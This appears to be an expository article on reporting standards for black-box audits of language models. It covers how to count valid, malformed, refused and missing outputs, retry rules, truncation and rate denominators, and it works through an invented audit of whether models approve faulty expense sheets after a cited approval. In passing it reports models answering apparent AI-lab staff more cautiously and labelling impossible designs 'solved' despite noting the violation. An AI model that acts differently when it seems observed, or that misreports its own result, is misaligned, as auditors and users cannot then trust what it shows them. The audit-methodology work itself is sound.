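# Reporting standards for black-box audits of language models: what a result record should contain

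## What a black-box audit measures and why its result needs a record

A black-box audit tests a language model for a stated behaviour by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The auditor does not see the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) or its internal states while it runs. Auditors use the method to look for demographic bias, confident falsehoods, help with dangerous tasks and many other behaviours.

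The public usually sees an audit's result as a percentage or a short verdict. The audit's record is the set of counts, settings and rules that another person needs to check the percentage and judge how far the verdict applies. Several organizations have published guidance on parts of such a record, but no single standard covers all of it.

### What queries can and cannot reveal

How much an auditor can learn depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. With black-box access, the auditor designs inputs, queries the system and analyses the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model draws its next word. White-box access opens the weights and internal states, and lets the auditor train the model further to see what behaviour surfaces. Outside-the-box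 access provides documents such as source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

An auditor can do a fair amount with queries alone, such as running a fixed set of test questions, writing prompts by hand to provoke a failure, borrowing prompts that broke another model, or having a program vary a prompt and keep the variants that work. The cause of an output is much harder to determine. Casper and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot study a provider's input and output filters separately from the model. A polite refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate program that intercepted the request, and the wording may be the same in both cases. Rare failures are also easy to miss, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

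*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nonetheless treats black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have. It argues that queries give concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, let the auditor devise new tests instead of relying on old logs, and work whatever the system contains. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want more than the minimum. But the paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer apparent employees of AI laboratories more cautiously.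 An audit measures how a system responds to the auditor's inputs, so the claim that ordinary users get the same behaviour needs separate evidence.

A *checkpoint* is one fixed set of trained model weights. An *endpoint* is the served system that answers requests. It consists of a checkpoint plus the provider's settings, filters and routing (the rules that decide which model handles which request). Auditors can query only an endpoint, but their verdicts tend to name a model, as if they had tested the checkpoint directly.

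*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined relay services, which resell access to other companies' models. It used obscure factual questions that the official model answers consistently, whether correctly or not, and that other models tend to answer differently. Of 28 relay endpoints on six platforms, 7 gave answers statistically inconsistent with the model they advertised. This is a reason to investigate those relays, but it doesn't prove that they swapped the model.

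A relay could also swap the model for only some of its traffic. Suppose an endpoint sends 70% of requests to the advertised model, which shows some behaviour 20% of the time, and the other 30% to a cheaper model, which shows it 2% of the time. The auditor would measure a rate of about 14.6% (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 2), which matches neither model.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) shows how to word a claim with this in mind. The paper audits a widely deployed language model that runs on users' devices, entirely through the public interface. It reports findings for the configuration that outside developers can reach and explicitly does not dispute the vendor's results for its private configurations.

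### From prompt to verdict

An audit measures how often a model shows a *target behaviour*. The behaviour has to be defined tightly enough that two people reading the same output would mostly agree on whether the output shows it. The auditor then writes prompts, often in more than one *condition*, or version of the test input, and compares how often the behaviour occurs in each. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name, so the names set the conditions.

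A completion is the text a model produces in response to a prompt. Most systems generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different completions, and auditors often request several. Each output the audit plan requires is a *requested completion*. Connections fail and servers time out, so getting one may take more than one *attempt*, or call to the endpoint, and all retries belong to the same requested completion. Some requested completions end in a *valid* output, which the auditor can judge under the rules fixed for the audit. Others are *malformed* or *refused*, or are still *missing* after every permitted attempt. The auditor needs separate rules to distinguish these outcomes.

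The valid outputs go to the *scorer*, the program, model or person that decides whether an output shows the target behaviour. Scorers make errors that readers would not guess from the final figure. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automatic scorers for biased language, including HurtLex, a dictionary of hurtful words. HurtLex flagged every refusal in the data. The software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in the dictionary. Without that entry, HurtLex flagged between 20% and 26% of refusals.

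A language model used as a scorer has a different weakness, because its own provider's filters can block a scoring request and leave a readable output without a score. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to annotate a validation set. The provider's content filter blocked the request for five examples, and no usable judgment came back.

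The auditor uses the scores to compute a *rate* for each condition, which is the share of outputs that show the target behaviour. A decision rule then turns the rates into a *decision label* for the tested checkpoint: flagged, not flagged, inconclusive or not auditable.

The layout of a test can affect an audit's result as much as the model does. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which sets a stricter threshold to guard against chance findings. But the models favoured whichever candidate was listed first, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect they measured. An auditor who always listed one group first could have mistaken the effect of the order for demographic bias. Readers can catch this mistake only if the record states the order.

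### A percentage without its record

The study by Kashif and colleagues also shows how much a single figure can leave out. They gave three small models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, prompts about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. One set of 360 responses concerned feelings about social situations, such as renting a room to the person, and another 360 concerned what action to take, for instance on housing assistance. Kashif and colleagues discarded refusals before scoring, as many bias audits do, but then examined what they had discarded.

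In the first set, 17.5% of the responses were refusals. This pooled figure is accurate but describes none of the models. Gemma and Mistral never refused, while Llama refused 52.5% of the time. A reader who sees only the pooled figure cannot tell which models refused.

The refusals were also uneven across nationalities. Llama refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts in the first set, compared with 20 of 60 American ones, and 58 of 60 compared with 33 of 60 in the second. After filtering, the second set had only two of Llama's answers about North Koreans left to score, compared with 120 from the other two models. Any bias rate for that group therefore measures almost entirely Gemma and Mistral. Kashif and colleagues conclude that the denominator of a reported bias rate is unspecified unless the refusal rate before filtering is also given.

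Even the refusal count depended on which type of apostrophe the filter matched. Twenty of Llama's refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", and a filter that matched only the straight one treated them as ordinary answers. With that filter, Llama's refusal rate in the second set would have looked 1.15 times as high for North Korean prompts as for American ones, whereas the corrected ratio was 1.76.

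An audit's result can also be uncertain. In the first set, Mistral, acting as scorer, flagged answers about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as answers about Americans. The 95% interval, roughly the range of values that are plausible given the data, ran from 2.35 to 16.17. Kashif and colleagues therefore treat the figure as evidence that a disparity exists, not as a precise estimate. Reporting only "five times as often" would make the figure look far more certain than it is. The study does show that a routine cleaning step can remove the outputs that matter, but it can't show how common this problem is across models, because all the refusals came from one model.

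### The demand for outside audits

Illinois has made the quality of audit reports a practical matter. On July 6, 2026, its governor signed SB 315, making it the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a "large frontier developer" must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year.

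The third-party auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's requirements on its published safety framework and related disclosures. The law does not require the auditor to test the model. The auditor's report must describe the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, but the required contents do not include counts of outputs, rates or intervals. However, the company must explain in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties to do so. To decide whether those assessments took place as described, the auditor will probably read behavioural test results and will need to know what was counted in them.

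The US government has so far preferred voluntary steps. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Bills in Congress would make independent audits mandatory, but none had become law as of November 2026, according to Tam's legal overview *United States*.

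In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, more than 100 signatories called on all frontier AI companies to embed outside evaluators, letting them work inside the company. They asked for evaluators who are independent and safe from retaliation, for several organisations with differing expertise, and for access equal to that of highly privileged employees. They also asked for openness about methods, findings and the nature of the access. Such access goes well beyond black-box testing, but most researchers, journalists and customers will still only be able to query the models. The letter presents embedded evaluation as a complement to wider access for independent researchers.

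Current reports often leave out context that readers need. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, rating each from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly it covered each kind of context. Reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for process integrity, which includes who paid for the evaluation. Practice may have improved since, but in 2026 evaluators told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*) that there were still no standards for what such reports include.

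NPR also reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to five, and according to the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. This disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give a clean result.

### An invented audit

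In a hypothetical audit, an auditor wants to know whether a model approves faulty accounts more readily when someone with authority has already approved them. Each of 100 prompts contains a short expense sheet with one planted arithmetic error and an instruction to check the sheet and end the answer with the word "correct" or "incorrect". The target behaviour is declaring the faulty sheet correct, and the scorer is a program that reads the last word.

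The invented audit has two conditions, with and without a cue. The cue is a sentence in the prompt in which the user mentions that an accountant has already approved the sheet. The prompts are otherwise identical. The auditor requests four completions for each prompt in each condition, for a total of 400 per condition. The counts are as follows.

| Invented audit: outcome of each requested completion | With the cue | Without the cue |
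|---|---:|---:|
| Requested completions | 400 | 400 |
| Valid outputs | 320 | 380 |
| – of these, outputs that show the target behaviour | 48 | 19 |
| Malformed outputs | 24 | 8 |
| Refused outputs | 48 | 8 |
| Missing outputs | 8 | 4 |

Valid, malformed, refused and missing outputs add up to 400 in each column. The column with the cue contains 48 twice by coincidence. In 48 cases a valid output approved the faulty sheet, and in 48 others the model or a provider filter declined to check it.

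## Sorting every requested completion into valid, malformed, refused or missing

In the invented audit, the auditor requested 400 completions in each condition, and every one of them ended in one of four ways. The counts therefore satisfy an identity:

requested = valid + malformed + refused + missing

With the cue, the 400 requested completions included 320 valid, 24 malformed, 48 refused and 8 missing. Without it, the 400 included 380 valid, 8 malformed, 8 refused and 4 missing. A record needs these four counts for each condition. Combined counts for the whole audit (800 = 700 + 32 + 56 + 12) would also add up, but they wouldn't show that there were six times as many refusals with the cue.

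The four counts add up to the number of requested completions only if each completion is assigned to exactly one category, and many outputs fit two. For example, a model might reply that it does not review financial documents. This is a refusal, but a program that only checks whether the last word is "correct" or "incorrect" would label it malformed. The auditor therefore needs to run the checks in a fixed order, looking for refusals before answers.

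The categories must also cover every call in the audit plan, including those never made. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 language models as judges, which score other models' text. They sorted every call into exactly one of three outcomes: a verdict, a refusal or a malformed output. But their credit with a provider ran out during one task, after 44 of 260 planned rows for one judge and 170 of 260 for another. The remaining 216 and 90 rows fit none of the three outcomes. They disclose the gap and give no main result for either judge on that task. In the four-way scheme, these rows are missing, with "never attempted" as the reason.

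The auditor should write down the sorting rules before seeing any scores. In the invented audit, the 24 malformed outputs with the cue might include replies such as "correct, apart from line 4". Counting all 24 as approvals would raise approvals from 48 to 72, and an auditor hoping for a striking result could find reasons to do it. If unforeseen outputs force a rule to change midway, the auditor can apply the new rule to both conditions and publish the counts under both the old and new rules.

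### Attempts, retries and final status

The table follows one requested completion in the invented audit, whose plan permits four attempts.

| Attempt (invented audit) | What came back | Entry in the log |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing within 60 seconds | Time-out |
| 2 | An error code: too many calls in the past minute | Rate limit |
| 3 | A reply with no text and no refusal code | Empty reply |
| 4 | A complete answer ending in "incorrect" | Usable reply |

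The requested completion counts once, as valid. The three failed attempts go into a separate log with their times and error codes. If the fourth attempt had failed too, the completion would count as missing.

Mixing attempts with requested completions makes every percentage ambiguous. Suppose the 400 requested completions with the cue took 437 attempts. The 48 refusals are then 12% of the requested completions but 11% of the attempts. If the provider's servers were busy and more attempts were needed, refusals would make up a smaller share of attempts even though the model had not changed.

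The log also has to distinguish a missing reply from an answer, because software can confuse the two. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model reviewed another's solutions to problems and accepted or rejected them. One reviewer's provider allowed only 8,000 tokens per minute (tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write). This limit cut off the reviews on 29% of problems, the endpoint returned empty text, and the software counted the empty text as "accept". The fix was to shorten the reviewer's input and regenerate every review under every condition, because regenerating only the failed reviews would have mixed results from two different tests.

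Calls can also fail more often in some test conditions than in others. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems, about half of which described physically impossible designs, and counted how often the models rejected the impossible ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon returned no answer to 15 of 20 impossible beam problems. Ten of those calls reached the 2,700-second time limit, and five ended after repeated errors in the test software. The model left only four of the other 56 problems unanswered. A reader who saw only the total, 19 of 76, might blame a bad connection. Yang and Wang count an unanswered impossible problem as a failure to reject it, but they also list unanswered calls in a separate column, so readers can count them differently.

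Retries bias a measured rate when the auditor makes them because of an output's content, but do little harm when they respond to faults unrelated to what the model would have written. Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 20% of its outputs, and the auditor retries once whenever an output shows it. The behaviour is then recorded only if it occurs twice in a row, so the recorded rate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the auditor instead retries once whenever the behaviour is absent, the recorded rate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%.

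A script that retries every reply it cannot use will overwrite refusals, which few auditors would do on purpose. With the cue, 48 of the invented audit's 400 requested completions ended in refusal. If each retry has the same 12% chance of refusal, retrying those 48 once would leave about six. The record would then show a refusal rate of 1.4% instead of 12%. If the refusals cluster on certain prompts, the retries also change which prompts supply the valid outputs.

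A defensible policy therefore permits retries only for time-outs, rate limits, server errors and empty replies that come without a refusal code. It sets the same maximum number of attempts in every condition. Time-outs are a borderline case, because a model that writes long answers is more likely to run out of time.

### The Mizan retry policy

*Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a set of test questions on Iraqi Arabic and Iraqi civic life, publishes its policy for handling empty replies, temporary errors and refusals. Each model may use up to 2,048 tokens per answer. If the reply is empty or a temporary error occurs, the software retries up to twice with a limit of 8,192 tokens and logs every recovery. The paper counts a refusal that recurs on every attempt as a failure on that question, and also reports these refusals separately.

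Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a perfect score in Modern Standard Arabic but did much worse than two related models on Iraqi comprehension. The item-level records showed that its misses were empty replies to the same seven questions in three separate runs, even with the higher token limit. When Alseelawi and Aljumaily sent the questions both through a reseller and directly to Anthropic, each reply carried the code "refusal", the category "cyber" and a count of zero output tokens. The questions asked for the meaning of everyday words such as *hassa* ("now") and *khosh* ("good"). Without the codes, a reader would have concluded that the model was less able to understand Iraqi Arabic than the other two.

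The policy retries every empty reply, including refusals that arrive empty. Claude Fable 5 refused the same questions every time, so the retries changed nothing, but with a model that refuses at random, they would have replaced some refusals with answers. Software can avoid this by checking the code the provider returns with the reply before retrying. The retries also use four times the original token limit, so the log should state the limit for each attempt.

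Even this careful paper has a refusal count that readers cannot fully reconcile. It reports six refusals among 50 Iraqi comprehension questions and a rate of 3.7% over all 190 automatically scored questions, which makes seven, but it doesn't say where the seventh belongs. Reporting all four counts for each part of the test would have shown this. Alseelawi and Aljumaily also had to retract two published runs in which technical failures left one language track with a score near zero, and one of the models appeared to have done worse than random guessing.

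### Precedents in surveys and clinical trials

Survey researchers have long had to account for people who never answer. *Standard Definitions*, published by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), lists codes for the final outcome of every telephone number or address in a sample. The codes fall into four groups: complete or partial interviews, eligible people who gave no interview, cases whose eligibility nobody could establish, and ineligible cases. Interviewers may enter a temporary code after each contact attempt, and the survey organisation assigns one final code at the end. An audit that separates attempts from requested completions follows the same principle.

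Reports of clinical trials include a similar count. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting randomised trials ask for a participant flow diagram, which shows how many people the researchers assigned to each treatment group, how many received the treatment, how many dropped out and why, and how many the analysis includes. These categories correspond only loosely to those of a model audit.

| Model audit | Nearest AAPOR outcome | Nearest entry in a CONSORT diagram |
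|---|---|---|
| Valid | Complete interview | Included in the analysis |
| Malformed | Partial interview or break-off | Excluded from the analysis, with the reason |
| Refused | Refusal | Withdrew or declined treatment |
| Missing | Non-contact | Lost to follow-up |

AAPOR's group for unknown eligibility has no counterpart, because the auditor writes every request and knows that it belongs in the sample.

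Auditors should not retry a refused prompt the way survey organisations often call back people who refused, hoping for a better moment. Calling back makes sense when a person has a settled opinion that the organisation wants to learn. But a language model's second reply is usually a new random draw, and its first refusal is behaviour that readers of the audit may care about.

Refusals need more care than server faults because a cue in the prompt can cause them. In a trial, researchers assign treatments at random so that the groups differ, apart from chance, only in the treatment. If the treatment then drives some people out of one group, those who remain are no longer comparable with the other group. Refusals caused by a cue can have the same effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that rewording an instruction can change whether a model answers at all, so an analysis of only the answered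 items covers a selected set.

### Rules for outputs that are hard to sort

Neither AAPOR nor CONSORT covers how an auditor should read a strange output, so the rules below are proposals. One of them mentions JSON, a text format that labels each part of an answer so that software can read it. The *finish reason* is the provider's short code for why the model stopped writing.

| Hard case | Proposed rule | What to keep with the raw text |
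|---|---|---|
| The parser (the program that extracts the answer) finds nothing in a complete output | Malformed; after any repair, run the new parser on all outputs in all conditions | Parser version and the counts before and after the repair |
| The output stops at the token limit | Malformed, even if the parser finds an answer | Finish reason, token limit and output length |
| The output contains conflicting answers | The place that the prompt named for the answer decides; if that place holds two answers, malformed | A mark for the contradiction |
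| The model does only part of the task | Valid if the part that the scorer needs is complete, otherwise malformed | A list of the absent parts |
| The output is valid JSON but contains a refusal | Refused | The parsed fields and the words that led to the decision |
| A provider filter or the model itself declines | Refused, with a separate count for each kind of evidence | The provider's code, word for word, and the number of tokens generated |
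| The model explains that the question has no determinable answer | Valid if the prompt allows this answer, otherwise malformed with a count of its own | The list of allowed answers |
| A judge model declines to score the output | The output stays valid but unscored, and a backup scorer named in advance judges it | The judge's version, reply and finish reason |

The software checks first for a refusal code, then for a finish reason that indicates truncation, then for a refusal in the text, and last for an answer. A written refusal cut off by the token limit therefore counts as malformed, but this should be rare because refusals tend to be short.

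A rule for partial compliance needs a threshold, and AAPOR asks survey researchers to set theirs in advance. One example in *Standard Definitions* counts a questionnaire as a break-off if the person answered less than half of the applicable questions, as partial if they answered 50% to 80%, and as complete if they answered more. In the invented audit, the scorer needs only the final word, so an answer that skips the explanation but ends in "incorrect" is valid.

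### Outputs that stop at the token limit

Auditors usually limit the number of tokens a model may generate. Output that reaches the limit stops there, perhaps mid-sentence.

A low output-token limit can account for nearly all parser failures. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a limit of 1,024 tokens truncated 9.6% of outputs, and the parser failed to extract an answer from 9.8%, almost all of them truncated. With a limit of 5,120 tokens, truncation fell to 3.2% and parser failures to 3.3%. The limit a model needs depends on the task. For one model and task in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens truncated 59.2% of outputs, while a limit of 1,024 truncated only 0.2%.

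A truncated output can also look valid. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) describes a judge model whose reasoning hit the output limit in 63.3% of 2,000 replies, while the parser still extracted a verdict. The paper excludes all of that judge's results from this condition, noting that "a parsed response is not a concluded one". Parsers with fallback rules make this mistake more likely. The parser in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* looks for a line that begins with "ANSWER:" and, if there is none, can accept the last number in the text. That number is often the result in a finished solution but may be an intermediate step in a truncated one, so an audit has to check the finish reason before parsing the output.

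Researchers disagree about how to count a truncated output. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) treats an unfinished solution as wrong. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) records three outcomes: correct, incorrect and stopped at the limit. Of its 278,700 outputs, 9,523 (3.4%) reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Counting truncated outputs as wrong is reasonable if the audit tests whether a user gets an answer within the limit, but it misleads readers who take the score as a measure of the model's ability.

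*Phantom Gains* (2026), which examines methods for improving models through further training, shows how marking truncated outputs wrong can mislead. After training with one method, a model wrote such long reasoning that 65.3% of its outputs at one checkpoint hit the 2,048-token limit, and the grader marked them wrong. The method looked like the most destructive in the study, although accuracy on the outputs that finished had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%. That increase isn't a fair measure either, because the model is probably more likely to finish easier problems. Readers need the truncation rate to see that both the overall score and the accuracy on finished outputs call for caution.

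Unequal truncation is a particular problem for audits that compare conditions. *Retrieved but not ranked* also reports a pilot in which the limit truncated 50% to 53% of answers when the prompt included extra context, but 38.6% when it did not. The project discarded the pilot. Higher limits reduced truncation from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, but the paper suggests that problem difficulty mattered at least as much as the limit.

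*CleanScore* (2026), a black-box audit, compares models' scores on published test questions with their scores on fresh versions. Its original limit of 320 tokens truncated between 11% and 41% of the outputs of five models on a set of maths problems. In one of three comparisons, leaving out every question with a truncated output changed the estimated difference from +0.015 to −0.008. The other two estimates barely changed. *CleanScore* then reran three models with a higher token limit and called a rerun adequate if at most 1% of outputs were truncated. One model still exceeded 1%, with 12 of 600 outputs truncated, 11 of them answers to fresh questions.

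The project chose the 1% threshold itself, and a higher truncation rate does not always invalidate a result. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* used its outputs to identify difficult problems. The sets it obtained with two different token limits had an overlap of 0.90, where 1 means identical sets, about the same as the 0.88 between two runs with the same limit. The paper could show this only because it measured truncation and repeated the evaluation. An auditor can choose the token limit in a pilot, use it in every condition and report truncated outputs as a separate count within the malformed ones.

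### Refusals, filters and honest doubt

The clearest evidence for separating refusals from malformed outputs comes from Bellibatlu and colleagues. In one of their tasks, language models judged which of two passages from medical research on COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Given the same prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the calls, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

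A full count for Sonnet shows what would happen if the categories ran together. Of 1,000 calls, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 a malformed output. Software that treated refusals as malformed would report that the judge broke the required format 41.7% of the time. The actual share is 22.4% of the 751 calls that the judge did not refuse, which is still a serious problem. (The 249 refusals are 24.9% of 1,000, slightly more than the paper's own 24.7%, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

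Sonnet's rate of malformed outputs also varied with the wording of the instruction, from 32.7% under one set of wordings to 12.2% under the other. With so many verdicts absent, Bellibatlu and colleagues could only place the judge's agreement with itself across wordings between 0.486 and 0.746.

Refusals are easy to overlook because providers report them differently. Anthropic uses the code "refusal", interfaces modelled on OpenAI's use "content_filter", and Google uses "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". Software that recognises only one of these would report a refusal rate of zero for the other providers' models. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept all of them and keep the original code for each call, but they count only refusals that the provider flags. A refusal written in plain text would be counted as malformed, so the zeros for Haiku and the 22 judges from other developers mean only that no provider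 flagged a refusal.

A refusal code does not show an outsider whether the model or a filter declined, as the argument of Casper and colleagues implies. In the Mizan case, the zero output tokens suggest, but do not prove, that something stopped the request before the model wrote anything. The auditor can still count coded and written refusals separately, and should describe them by their evidence ("flagged by the provider", "written in the text") rather than by a presumed cause.

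A rule for detecting written refusals needs to consider more than single words. A model in the invented audit might reply, "I can't find any errors. Correct." A filter that searches for "can't" would sort this as refused and exclude it from the count, although approving a faulty sheet is the target behaviour. The opposite error can occur with JSON. A model can enter "incorrect" as its verdict but write in the explanation field that it doesn't review financial documents. A parser that reads only the verdict would accept this refusal as a valid answer.

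An honest "cannot answer" is an assessment of the task, so it differs from a refusal. In the study by Yang and Wang, "cannot solve" is the right response to an impossible design, and counting it as a refusal would discard correct answers. In *JudgeSense*, several judges replied "UNCLEAR" to prompts that allowed only a rating from 1 to 5, and Bellibatlu and colleagues counted those replies as malformed. This is consistent with their instructions, but such replies should be counted separately. If many outputs express doubt, the prompt may be ambiguous, and the auditor may want to add "cannot tell" to the allowed answers before the main run.

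When a judge model or its provider's filter declines to score an output, as in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the score is missing, but the tested model did produce an output, which should not be counted as a refusal. The results from *JudgeSense* suggest that many scores can be missing for sensitive material. An auditor who used Sonnet to score medical outputs might lose a quarter of the scores, and the missing ones would probably be concentrated in particular topics. A person or a second model can score these outputs, provided that the plan names the backup in advance and the record states which outputs it scored.

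### Answers that contradict the rest of the output

Some outputs parse correctly but contradict themselves. Yang and Wang asked models to label each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". They examined 74 replies in which three models had accepted an impossible design. In 27 of them, all from Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the text stated or displayed the violation, but the label read "solved". Software that acts on the label would pass the design on, so Yang and Wang classified these replies by their labels and reported the contradictions separately.

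In the invented audit, too, a model might write that line 4 does not add up and then end with "correct". The prompt said that the last word gives the verdict, so the output is valid and shows the target behaviour. Some readers will object that the model did find the error, but they can recount if the auditor has kept the raw text and marked the contradictions. The difference between the two counts is itself informative.

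Parser failures in complete outputs mostly happen because the model uses a different format from the one the auditor expected. *CleanScore* specified a fixed phrase for the answer, but two models from Alibaba's Qwen family used it in only 2.7% and 8.8% of outputs and put their answers in a box instead, as in typeset mathematics. *CleanScore* concludes that an audit should check format compliance before scoring. It is legitimate to repair a parser afterwards, but repairing it for only one condition's outputs would create a difference between conditions that the model did not produce.

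### Checking the sorting by hand

Any sorting program makes errors, as the apostrophe problem in the study by Kashif and colleagues showed. To measure them, the auditor draws a random sample of outputs from each category in each condition and has two people label it independently, without seeing the program's labels. A third person can settle disagreements. Missing outputs have no text to read, so the auditor checks the log of attempts instead.

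Sampling from every category matters because a small error rate in a large category can outweigh a larger one in a small category. Suppose the auditor in the invented audit had sampled 50 of the 320 valid outputs with the cue and found two refusals. That 4% would imply about 13 hidden refusals among the 320. Suppose also that a check of all 48 refused outputs had shown three of them to be answers. The corrected estimate would then be 48 − 3 + 13 = 58 refusals. This estimate would be rough, since two in 50 is compatible with a true share between about 1% and 13%, or between 4 and 43 hidden refusals.

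The record can present the result as a small table with the program's categories as rows and the human labels as columns. Readers can then work out how many of the program's refusals were real and, after weighting each category by its size, how many of the real refusals the program identified. A single overall agreement figure would mostly reflect the easy valid outputs.

Yang and Wang ran a check of this type on the program that looked for stated violations in the replies. A language model from a different family than the tested one labelled 94 replies without access to the program's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 83. They matched on all 38 replies that the program had classed as stating a violation, but on only 32 of those (84%) when the limit values quoted by the model also had to match. The plan had required 85%, so Yang and Wang describe the support for their program as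 partial. A person would have been a more independent check, because two language models can misread a reply in the same way.

If the check leads the auditor to repair the program, the repaired version needs to be checked on a new sample. The old sample would make the program look more accurate than it is, because the auditor wrote the repair to fix the errors found in that sample.

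## Rates and denominators when some outputs cannot be scored

In the invented audit, 48 outputs with the cue approved the faulty expense sheet. That is 15.0% of the 320 valid outputs, or 12.0% of the 400 requested completions. Both rates are correct, but they measure different things, and neither accounts for what the 80 invalid outputs might have contained.

### Two rates from the same counts

The *rate over valid outputs* measures how often the target behaviour occurs among outputs that the scorer can judge. The *rate over requested completions* measures how often a request produces an output that visibly shows the behaviour.

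| Invented audit | With the cue | Without the cue | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate over valid outputs | 48/320 = 15.0% | 19/380 = 5.0% | 10.0 points |
| Rate over requested completions | 48/400 = 12.0% | 19/400 = 4.75% | 7.25 points |

The rate over requested completions equals the rate over valid outputs times the share of outputs that are valid (0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 with the cue, and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 without it). The 7.25-point difference combines two effects of the cue, which raises the approval rate among valid outputs from 5% to 15% and lowers the valid share from 95% to 80%.

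With the cue, the model caught the error in 272 of 400 cases (68%), not the 88% that readers might infer from the 12.0%, because 80 outputs have no score. Without the cue, it caught the error in 361 of 400 (90.25%). Someone who sends a faulty sheet with the cue is therefore about 22 percentage points less likely to get the right verdict, which is a larger effect than either difference in the table.

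An auditor could also exclude malformed and missing outputs as technical failures but keep refusals as genuine responses, which gives 48/368 = 13.0% with the cue and 19/388 = 4.9% without it. Readers can't tell from "13%" alone which denominator was used, so the fraction belongs next to the percentage.

### Why outputs have no score

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Their sense of "missing" is broader than the category in the invented audit, so *unscored* here means malformed, refused and missing outputs together. (Valid outputs that a judge model declined to score would belong with them, but the invented audit has none.)

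Data are *missing completely at random* if every output has the same chance of going unscored, whatever the prompt, condition or result. This would happen if a network fault hit calls at random. The unscored outputs would then differ from the scored ones only by chance, so the rate over valid outputs would need no correction.

Data are *missing at random* if the chance that an output is missing depends only on things the auditor has recorded. Suppose long expense sheets lead to long answers, which hit the token limit more often. Suppose also that, among sheets of the same length, the limit cuts off approvals and rejections equally often. Long sheets will then be underrepresented among the valid outputs, but the auditor can correct for this because the record contains the length of every sheet.

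Data are *missing not at random* if the chance that a result is missing depends on the unseen result, even among outputs that look alike in the record. For example, a model may write out the whole calculation when it rejects a sheet but only one line when it approves one. The token limit would then remove mostly rejections, and the approval rate over valid outputs would be too high by an unknown amount.

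An auditor can often rule out the simplest case by comparing the share of outputs that go unscored in each condition. In the invented audit, the shares are 20% with the cue and 5% without, a difference far too large to be chance. But no test on the same data can distinguish the other two cases, because telling them apart requires results the auditor does not have.

Refusals don't fit this scheme well. A timeout may cut off an answer before the auditor sees it, whereas a refusal is a response the auditor has seen. The missing result is the answer the model would have given if it had not refused, and whether that matters depends on what the auditor is trying to measure.

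### When the condition itself removes outputs

Dropping unscored outputs is most dangerous when the condition under test caused them. Suppose, in a variation on the invented audit, that half of the 100 sheets contain an obvious error and half a subtle one. With or without the cue, the model never approves an obvious error and approves a subtle one 20% of the time. The cue therefore has no effect on the model's judgment, but it does make the model refuse in 160 of the 200 completions for sheets with obvious errors, perhaps because an accountant's approval of such an error looks like fraud.

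| Variation on the invented audit | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Valid outputs for obvious errors | 40 | 200 |
| Valid outputs for subtle errors | 200 | 200 |
| Approvals, all of subtle errors | 40 | 40 |
| Rate over valid outputs | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Rate over requested completions | 10.0% | 10.0% |

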